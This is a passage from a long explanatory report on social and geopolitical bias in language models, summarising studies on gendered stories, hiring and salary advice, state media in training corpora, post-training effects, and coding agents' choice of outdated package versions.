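If a model's advice about a scan changes with the patient's income even when the scan is free, the scan's price cannot be the reason. To rule out other reasons, the test case would also have to specify travel costs and time off work, which can make a free scan unaffordable, and any health risks the model might otherwise infer from poverty. If the patient has to pay, the model should still mention that the scan is the better test, so the patient can look for help with the cost.

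Researchers would also need to repeat each request, since answers vary from run to run, and include an irrelevant label to check whether any extra detail changes the advice. Doctors who have not seen the income labels should decide which tests each case requires. Without that standard, researchers could not tell whether a difference between rich and poor patients means that the poor get too few scans or that the rich get too many.

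## Gender, race and age: reflection, amplification and reversal

A surgeon in a story can be any gender, so a single story can't show whether a model is skewed. Researchers generate many stories and compare the surgeons' genders with a record, such as labour statistics or a survey. The output *reflects* the record if it has the same skew, *amplifies* the skew if it leans further the same way, and *reverses* it if it leans the other way. As an invented example, suppose women are 30% of the surgeons in the record and a model writes 1,000 stories about surgeons.

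| | Women among the 1,000 surgeons | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 300 | 20 points towards men, as in the record |
| Amplification | 100 | 40 points towards men |
| Reversal | 650 | 15 points towards women |

With 400 women, the stories would be less skewed than the record without reversing it.

Whether a model reflects or amplifies a skew depends on the baseline researchers choose. If women are 30% of real surgeons but 15% of surgeons in films, a model that makes 15% of its surgeons women reflects the skew in films and amplifies the one in the workforce. Most studies compare a model's output with real-world statistics rather than its training data, so what looks like amplification by the model may already have been in the text it learned from.

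### Occupations in answers and in stories

The best-known evidence of reflection is older than chatbots. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, studied word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. (*Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2017.) The embeddings came from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. For each of 50 occupations, the researchers calculated

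association = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) ÷ standard deviation of all these similarities

where the female words include "she" and "daughter" and the male words "he" and "son". The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's actual share of each occupation in American statistics for 2015. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with census data was 0.84.

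A model can exaggerate gender skews even when its outputs correlate highly with real figures. If women make up 20, 40, 60 and 80% of workers in four jobs, and a model gives 5, 35, 65 and 95%, the correlation is 1 but the model exaggerates every skew.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers about gender roles with the characters they write. The researchers asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then put the same question to eight models. The five general-purpose models' answers correlated with the survey at 0.81 on average. The researchers also asked the models for scripts and other media about a person from each country in the same roles, without mentioning gender, and recorded the main character's gender.

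Averaged over the 22 roles, the five models' answers put the share of men at 44%, but 66% of the characters they wrote were men. For cooks, the share was 16% in the answers and 79% in the scripts. Research on film and television has found that about 75% of characters are male, and Kazemi and colleagues think the models reproduce that imbalance. If so, the scripts reflect one kind of text in the corpus. However, the researchers did not examine any training data, and the 44% depends on their decision to count an answer such as "most often men" as 75% male.

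The scripts shifted towards men in most roles, including those that people associate with women, rather than simply exaggerating each stereotype. For cooks, this shift reversed the models' own answers.

The shift also depended on language. In English, it was small for the three countries outside the United States. It was four to six times larger in Hindi for India and Yoruba for Nigeria, and about twice as large in Swahili for Kenya. There was no shift in Hausa. A developer who tested only in English would have missed most of the problem. One model, UlizaLlama3, leaned towards women instead. Its makers had trained it further on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers.

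Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which generated stories over-represented women on average, but women's share of characters still followed the stereotyped order across jobs. In the four-job example, shares of 40, 55, 70 and 85% would fit that pattern. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the disagreement between this study and their own partly to their prompts, which specified a role, a nationality and often a local language. The two studies also identified characters' gender in different ways.

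### Women made younger

Training data can misrepresent the ages of women and men before a model learns from it. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared nearly 1.4 million online images and videos with the American census. The census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men, but the women in the images were consistently younger than the men. Among celebrities, whose true ages are public, the gap was 6.5 years on the film database IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but younger in Google's images.

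Text has the same slant. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more a social category such as "intern" or "chief of staff" was associated with men, the more it was associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the age gap was 1.3 years.

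Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification. The résumés certainly distort the census, which has no such gap to amplify. But the 1.6-year gap is smaller than the gaps they found among celebrities online, so the résumés could equally be a weakened reflection of a distorted online record. Images of celebrities and invented résumés are too different for the comparison to settle the question.

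When the model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave older men the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. The extra benefit of age for men was 0.04 points a year, or 1.2 points over thirty years. This small difference could matter if an employer interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants. The model had also already given women less experience in the résumés it was scoring, so an employer who used it for both steps would add one skew to the other.

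### Explicit and implicit tests

An *explicit* test of bias asks a model openly about a group or gives it a chance to endorse a stereotype, while an *implicit* test measures stereotyping in a task that seems to be about something else. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 both. On a standard explicit test, with questions such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

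For the implicit test, the researchers adapted a psychological experiment that measures how quickly people pair words. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", beside each. The score for school subjects is

bias = share of science subjects labelled "boy" + share of humanities subjects labelled "girl" − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and an even division gives zero. In a typical reply, GPT-4 labelled five of seven sciences "boy" and five of seven humanities "girl", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black", for the maximum score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

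Bai and colleagues also tested whether models that pair words this way make biased decisions. They had models write short profiles of two people and divide two tasks between them. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop and Julia the wedding workshop, and to recommend white candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. The models did not disadvantage every minority, and they favoured gay candidates. When GPT-4's score on the word-pairing task was one point higher, the odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 paired the words and made the decision in the same prompt, so the word pairs may have influenced the decision.

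One objection is that the word test measures knowledge of stereotypes. A model needs to know that people associate engineering with boys in order to recognise a sexist joke, and when it is told to label every word, it has little else to base its answers on. Bai and colleagues partly agree. They do not necessarily want a model to score zero, because it might then be unable to detect stereotypes, and they treat a high score as a reason to investigate further.

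Letting a model reason before it answers can lower its bias score. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for 15 stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13, while GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 0.41. Those two models also differ in other ways. Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

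*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models pair words from Straattaal, a Dutch street language, with the names of people from migrant backgrounds. This bias was strongest in larger and newer models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. It grew when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups, much as it did in the German study when the prompt named the dialect.

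### Salary advice and hiring

A test of knowledge can also miss bias that appears in advice. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, told four models to answer exam questions as a woman, a man, a refugee or another identity. Only five of 720 comparisons between identities showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy, fewer than the 36 or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

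The researchers then had users state their identity and ask what salary to request for a job in Denver. This time 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) were significant, when chance would produce about 20. The models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men, and gave lower figures to Black and Hispanic users and to refugees. The researchers also combined the identities with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests, but because these personas were chosen as extremes, the result is weak evidence about typical users.

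In a third experiment, users gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was right. Wherever the difference was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that training may have made models agree too readily with groups that are usually stereotyped. The same model could therefore approve a woman's wrong answer and recommend too little pay for her work.

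Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a reversal of the historical bias in hiring. That bias appeared in an American experiment published in 2004, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 job applications. According to Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, applicants with typically white names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with typically Black names and identical résumés.

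Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race and gender, and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. With details from Meta, for example, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points.

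The gap for these models vanished when they had to reason before deciding, but returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning. Removing names would not solve the problem, because membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college was enough to produce a gap.

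Passages praising diversity in Meta's description might have made the models more likely to favour minorities, but the gap remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted them. The instruction not to discriminate is another possible cause, since it was present throughout.

| Study | What the models did | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Divided two jobs between two people | White candidates |
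| Guilbeault and colleagues | Scored résumés one at a time | Older men, but also young women over young men |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Advised users on what salary to request | Men, in many of the comparisons |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chose whom to interview, one résumé at a time | Black candidates and women |

The form of the task explains part of the conflict. Bai and colleagues presented their models with two people who had no relevant differences, so a stereotype was one of the few things a decision could be based on. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when they asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. But it still approved unfavourable roles 85% of the time for members of marginalised groups and 59% of the time for others, so the form of the task cannot explain a preference in the opposite direction.

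The remaining differences include the warnings against discrimination, the realistic company details and the models themselves. Hiring is also a well-known setting for discrimination, so post-training may have made models more careful there than with wedding workshops. None of the four studies varied all these factors together, so an employer cannot infer the direction of a model's bias from a published test and has to check it with its own prompt and the kind of résumé it receives.

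### The argument from accurate reflection

Some people argue that a model which mirrors reality is not biased. On this view, if most engineers are men, a model that associates engineering with men has simply learned a fact. The argument holds only if the text records the world accurately, the user wants a description of the world, and describing it does no harm.

The best evidence for the first premise is the correlation of 0.90 between word associations and employment. The embeddings contained a good estimate of who does which job, although nobody had given them labour statistics. *AI biases as asymmetries* also points out that language models need such uneven associations between words to perform their basic functions.

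But in the same embeddings, typically white names were closer to pleasant words than typically Black names were. No statistic could make that association accurate, because it reflects how writers feel about the names. A corpus can therefore record employment accurately and still contain prejudice. It can also be wrong about plain facts, as with women's ages. Official figures can mislead too, because surveys tend to undercount women in informal work. Kazemi and colleagues' survey matched India's labour statistics well for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer but poorly for informal work.

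Users sometimes want a model to describe the world as it is. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of a researcher who analyses old job advertisements to work out whether men or women held the jobs. The researcher needs the model's gender associations, and deleting them would make it useless for the task. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put it, "eliminating bias is eliminating information". In Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI’s Very Human Biases* (2026), the psychologist Tessa Charlesworth describes a study in which people were more likely to choose AI that reflects the world as it is, biases included, than AI that challenges their biases.

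However, many requests don't ask for a description. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put two Turkish sentences through Google Translate in 2016, it returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The user wanted to know what the Turkish meant, and the Turkish did not specify gender. The translation also didn't describe the workforce fairly. A program that always picks the more likely pronoun turns every doctor into a man, which is an example of the amplification by decoding described earlier.

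The third premise is strongest where hiding a fact would do more harm than stating it. A campaigner can't use a model to challenge the shortage of women in engineering if its output hides that shortage. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue for "awareness" over "blindness" for a similar reason. Because people can know a stereotype and still act fairly, the researchers would rather build systems that can do the same than try to erase the knowledge.

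Descriptions can nevertheless change what people believe. Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search Google, some for pictures of occupations and others for unrelated things such as apples. Those who found a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than those who found a picture of a man. AI output could have a similar effect, particularly since people tend to treat it as objective, as Charlesworth warns in Kellogg Insight. But the pictures gave a distorted view of the occupations, and the experiment measured beliefs immediately after the search. The experiment is therefore good evidence that inaccurate depictions mislead people, but much weaker evidence that accurate ones do harm.

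The argument therefore works only when someone asks for a fact about a population and the model gives the right figure. It does not cover most of the experiments in this section, where models wrote stories, advised a user or chose between candidates.

### Describing a population and deciding about a person

A true statement about a group can be irrelevant to a decision about one of its members. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for engineering jobs, and half of each group are qualified. Most of the qualified applicants are men (40 of 50), but a woman who applies has the same 50% chance of being qualified as a man. A model that marks her down because most engineers are men uses the share of engineers who are women when it should use the share of female applicants who are qualified.

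The case is harder when the groups really do differ. If women in a field have two years' less experience than men on average, gender is a clue to experience. But a résumé normally lists the applicant's experience, and once a model has that figure, the group average adds nothing on that point. For qualities the résumé leaves out, using the group average might make the model's predictions slightly more accurate, but it would penalise people for their group. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that whether fairness should override accuracy has to be decided separately for each use, such as college admissions.

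A woman seeking salary advice before an interview may find it useful to know that women in the job earn less than men. But if the model recommends that she request less because of that gap, its advice helps perpetuate the gap.

Stories fit neither category, since a script about a cook neither reports a statistic nor judges a real person. The cook in any one script can be of any gender, so a skew appears only across many scripts. Kazemi and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a target for the gender balance. Matching what local people say about who does a job would repeat patterns that they may be trying to change, while an even split would impose the developer's values on them. Prompting did not reliably achieve either target. When the researchers asked for balanced representation, seven of the eight models overrepresented women, and the correlation between GPT-5.1's casting and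 the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22, which means its casting slightly tended to go against the survey's pattern.

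## Which stage of training puts the bias in

When a model writes too many male characters or ranks rich countries above poor ones, the skew can come from the training text, post-training, decoding settings or the wording of the request. People usually blame the training text because it is skewed in the same direction. They may be right, but the similarity alone doesn't show that the text caused the skew.

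In its summary of *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), the Russian research institute AIRI reports that Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model, favoured the American view of disputed events 50% of the time and the Chinese view 21.4% of the time. AIRI attributes this to "Western-centric training data". But the study tested finished models, so post-training could also be the cause. If Qwen had favoured the Chinese view, its Chinese training text would have seemed an equally good explanation.

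The data for both stages can also lean the same way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sampled the training data of the open model OLMo 2 and classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Data for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Late pretraining | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.1 |
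| Post-training on sample answers | 1.5% | 0.13% | 11.8 |
| Post-training on preferences | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

If OLMo 2's answers lean left, either stage of training could be responsible. In other cases, as when models favoured Black candidates in hiring tests, the bias is the opposite of the historical one, so old text is unlikely to be the cause.

Researchers can get better evidence by comparing a base model with the finished model built from it, although the test may miss a preference the base model has. They can also train a model further on chosen text while keeping everything else the same. This shows how the text can affect a model, but not how it affected a commercial model trained on a different corpus. Finally, they can trace an output to particular documents, which works for a distinctive phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy" but poorly for a general attitude.

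### State media in the corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the most thorough case that the bias comes from the training corpus. Five of its six studies concern China. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that the Chinese government appears to have scripted, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

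The first study searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of the same wording. It found matches in 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of this text.

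Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state media. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The state media phrases weren't easier to guess, because web pages continued them in more varied ways. The models had therefore probably seen state media text in training, but neither study shows that this text changed their answers about China.

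In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, whose training data contained very little Chinese, and gave three copies extra pretraining. One copy was trained on scripted articles, another on other Chinese news of similar topic, date and length, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text. All three then had the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a copy that had no extra pretraining.

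After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets of documents had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without extra pretraining answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

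The training documents caused this result, because the copies differed in nothing else, and it held in a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. But the 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The scripted articles also came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material better, so the same articles scattered through a full corpus might have less effect.

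In the fourth and fifth studies, commercial models answered the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese version 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When models did the judging, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the newer GPT-4o. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party gave similar results.

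These audits changed only the language of the question, so they show that language affects the answer, but not why. State media is one possible reason. Chinese writers may also be more favourable to China without direction from the state, or developers may do less post-training in Chinese.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government, compared with answers in English. Questions about the United States and China in the same languages didn't show this pattern, so answers in those languages aren't simply more positive in general. The finding is still a correlation, and differences in wealth or in how much text countries put online might explain it. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the comparison with newer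 models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this tendency.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the base and finished versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western labs and four from Chinese labs. Across 28 pairs of countries, each model read about invented clashes, such as one country shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. To filter out preferences based on order or wording, the researchers reversed the order of the countries and also asked which had acted *less* justifiably.

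They measured favourability to China in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the model sides with China, so zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, which is not significantly different from zero, and +2.91 after post-training. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in odds, but 18 is the finished model's odds (e^2.91 ≈ 18.4). The base model's odds were e^−0.15, or about 0.86, so the odds rose about 21-fold (e^3.06). In probabilities, that is roughly a move from 46% to 95%.

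Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven models moved toward their developer's home region, but they scored this only by the models' attitude to China. The three Western models became less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable, while the fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly the other way. A Western model that becomes less favourable to China doesn't necessarily prefer its own country. The finished version of Mistral, a French model, was unfavourable to France in English (−1.46) and favourable only in French (+0.45).

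If each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, a split of at least six to one would happen one time in eight, so the count is weak evidence. A test that also included the size of each shift gave a stronger result (p = 0.032). Qwen had by far the largest shift among the Chinese models and was the only one that ended up clearly favouring China.

The base models' scores are the weakest part of the argument. A base model that always chose the answer labelled A would also score zero, because reversing the countries cancels out its choices. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have made the test sensitive to a preference that was already there. The size of the preference also depends on the test, since the finished Qwen's log-odds fell to +0.84 when it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing.

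The title's contrast between humans and data is also too sharp, because the sample answers and ratings used in post-training are data too.

### Exchanging the post-training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a design that doesn't rely on the base model's score. They studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two sets of sample answers, running each combination three times with different random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of training).

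To test whether the biases came from pretraining or from the sample answers, the researchers checked whether models with similar biases tended to share a base model or a set of sample answers. They scored every finished model on 32 biases and measured how well each grouping fitted the scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by sample answers 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the sample answers, but 0.104 is still a poor fit, so much of the variation must come from something else. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had post-trained showed the same pattern.

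Qwen's neutral base score doesn't prove that its preference for China came from post-training, because a base model can appear neutral and still determine which way a bias will go. Itzhak and colleagues tested for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), but after their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the sample answers, most copies kept the direction associated with their base model.

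"Pretraining" here includes architecture as well as the corpus, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. The controlled experiment also tested only training on sample answers, and training on human preferences might have changed the biases more.

### When stereotypes appear during training

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured social stereotypes in more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one that says Italy is full of "lazy people" and one that says it is full of "diligent people". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the score rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little after that, including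 in post-training.

The researchers then checked whether the preferences matched the corpus, using a standard measure of how strongly two words are associated:

association = log(P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)))

P(a) and P(b) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and P(a, b) is the share that contains both. Suppose, for illustration, that one word is in 1% of passages and another is in 10%. By chance, both would appear in 0.1% of passages, so if both appear in 0.3%, the association is log 3. The models tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when its words were more strongly associated in the corpus. This correlation was absent at the start of training and consistently significant from step 2,000, which is good evidence that the models learned the stereotypes from the corpus.

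Changing the corpus had less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random seeds varied by 3.94 percentage points in their overall score on one benchmark, and by 19.44 points on stereotypes about physical appearance.

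Post-training can change a model's behaviour even when its bias score stays the same. A finished model can still give the stereotyped sentence a higher probability but avoid writing it in reply to a user. GPT-4 similarly passed an explicit test of bias but failed an implicit one.

### Reward models are not neutral judges

Pretraining can also affect a model through post-training, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

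Reward models built on Llama scored words about achievement and independence higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships. In one pair, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. Pretrained Llama and Gemma differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

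Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. Reducing it substantially took at least about 100,000 human comparisons of answers, and even that didn't close the gap between either model and Qwen. Yang's dialect tests, however, showed that reward models don't pass on every slant in a consistent direction.

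The mathematics of preference training shows why this matters. In the ideal case, the finished model's probability for an answer is proportional to the base model's probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training follows it. For a choice between answers A and B, this gives

finished log-odds = base log-odds + β(r_A − r_B)

For Qwen, the formula gives −0.15 for pretraining and +3.06 for post-training. But if Alibaba used a reward model, some of the +3.06 could also come from the data that model was pretrained on.

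### How both findings can hold

The two studies measured different preferences. Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and institutions, which are the main subjects of state-coordinated text. Bladon and Bent used invented clashes and left out the topics on which they expected Chinese labs' preferences to be strongest, such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. A corpus could affect how a model describes the Communist Party without affecting which side it favours in a dispute over airspace. The studies also used different models and languages. Waight and colleagues got their clearest results from questions in Chinese, while Bladon and Bent got their main result in English.

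The two sets of results agree better where they overlap. When Bladon and Bent switched from English to Chinese, all seven base models became more favourable to China, by an average of 0.32. The finished models' average shift was 0.52, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Part of the language effect therefore seems to exist before post-training, as a corpus effect would. (The evidence is thinner than seven models suggest, because Mistral's base model almost never answered with A or B, and the GLM base model may already have had some post-training.)

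Waight and colleagues also found that post-training matters. When they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, the scripted articles had a weaker effect on the model's answers.

A test with invented country names suggests how pretraining and post-training can combine to produce bias. The finished Qwen model rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. Alibaba's post-training is unlikely to have covered either name, so Qwen probably relied on what it had learned in pretraining about which names sound Chinese or English. Post-training could then have turned that knowledge into a preference.

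Tests of finished models can't separate these influences. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both English and Chinese. An earlier audit, *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. The corpus, post-training or both could have produced either result.

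### What experiment would settle it

To measure how much each stage contributes to a preference for China, researchers could train models of the same design from scratch on two corpora, one with state-coordinated text and one without it. They would then post-train models from each corpus in two ways, using either the developer's usual version or one with nothing that favours any country. They would need to repeat every combination with several random seeds and use a test that works equally well on base and finished models. The results, in log-odds of siding with China, might look like this (the numbers are invented).

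| | Neutral post-training | Developer's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus without state media | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Corpus with state media | 0.5 | 3.0 |

In this example, state media adds 0.5 with neutral post-training and 2.0 with the developer's. The developer's post-training adds 1.0 on its own, so the two causes together add 3.0. Because 1.5 of that comes from their combination, no single percentage can describe the corpus's share. If the total were only 1.5, the sum of the two separate effects, the corpus would account for a third.

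Cost is the main obstacle to pretraining the same model on different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive to be realistic. It is feasible for small models, as the 25 data mixtures show, but the results might not apply to large ones. In the audits by Waight and colleagues, the difference between Chinese and English answers was greater in the larger commercial models.

A cheaper experiment, which doesn't require training a new model, could at least show which step of post-training changes a preference. Bladon and Bent suggest testing copies of a model saved after each step. OLMo's developers already publish such copies, and commercial developers that keep copies of their own models could run the same test.

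## What changes when the model acts as an agent

A chatbot's user can see the assumptions in its answer and question them. Suppose the café owner in Nakuru instead asks an agent to build a booking website. The agent must choose the programming language, the database, the payment service, the date format and the version of every library, and the owner may look only at the finished site. A wrong choice can take effect before anyone has seen it. But an agent can also look up current facts before it acts.

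Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects that named no tools. Its most common choice was to write its own solution, which it did in 12 of 20 categories. When asked to add feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), it built its own system instead of recommending a commercial product. Amplifying, which published the study, points out that the agent also installs packages and commits the code, so the tool it picks ends up in the released software.

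Some of these defaults are strong. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models wrote Python for at least 93.5% of tasks in all but one of its test sets, even when the set included solutions in many languages.

### Sixty tasks and the versions that agents chose

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often coding agents choose outdated software. They took the ten most-downloaded packages from each of six package systems and, for each package, prepared a request for a feature without naming any package. One request was for a Python script for heavy matrix calculations, which an agent would probably write using the NumPy library. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did each of the 60 tasks three times.

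A run counted as stale if the version the agent wrote down would not fetch the package's latest release. The table leaves out runs where the agent did not use the package.

| Package system | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated jobs on GitHub) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
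| Go modules | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of systems. Without GitHub Actions, they fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

GitHub Actions has no command that adds a component and fills in its version, so both agents wrote the versions from memory, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. In npm, `npm install react` installs the newest version of React, so the agent does not need to know the number or decide to check it. Agents working in PyPI mostly used a similar command, and in a few cases wrote an open-ended range that allowed the latest release.

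The same model, with the same training data, was always out of date in one system and never in another. This is strong evidence that an ordinary tool can keep a model's outdated knowledge from affecting the result. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the packages also differ, and npm contributed only 17 runs. But the Cargo results support the same conclusion. Cargo has a command that fetches the latest release, and the agent used outdated versions only when it typed the version number itself.

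In Maven, where looking up a version takes an extra step, the Opus agent consulted the official package index in 24 of 30 runs. The DeepSeek agent did so in 14, mostly for one framework, and wrote other versions from memory.

Looking up a version did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date, so it got old versions of two packages. In another run, it found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

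Some stale choices were deliberate and probably right. One task asked for a project that would run on Java 7, and both agents usually picked an old release of the Kotlin language that still supported Java 7. The study also counted any version older than the latest release as stale, however small the difference. Its rates measure how often agents chose an outdated version, whereas PinTrace counted versions with known security flaws.

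Sharma and colleagues then tested a program that blocks stale versions. It intercepts the agent's package list before the file is saved to disk and compares each entry with the official registry. If a version is stale or a package doesn't exist, the program rejects the file and returns a message with the latest version, if there is one. The agent then has to try again.

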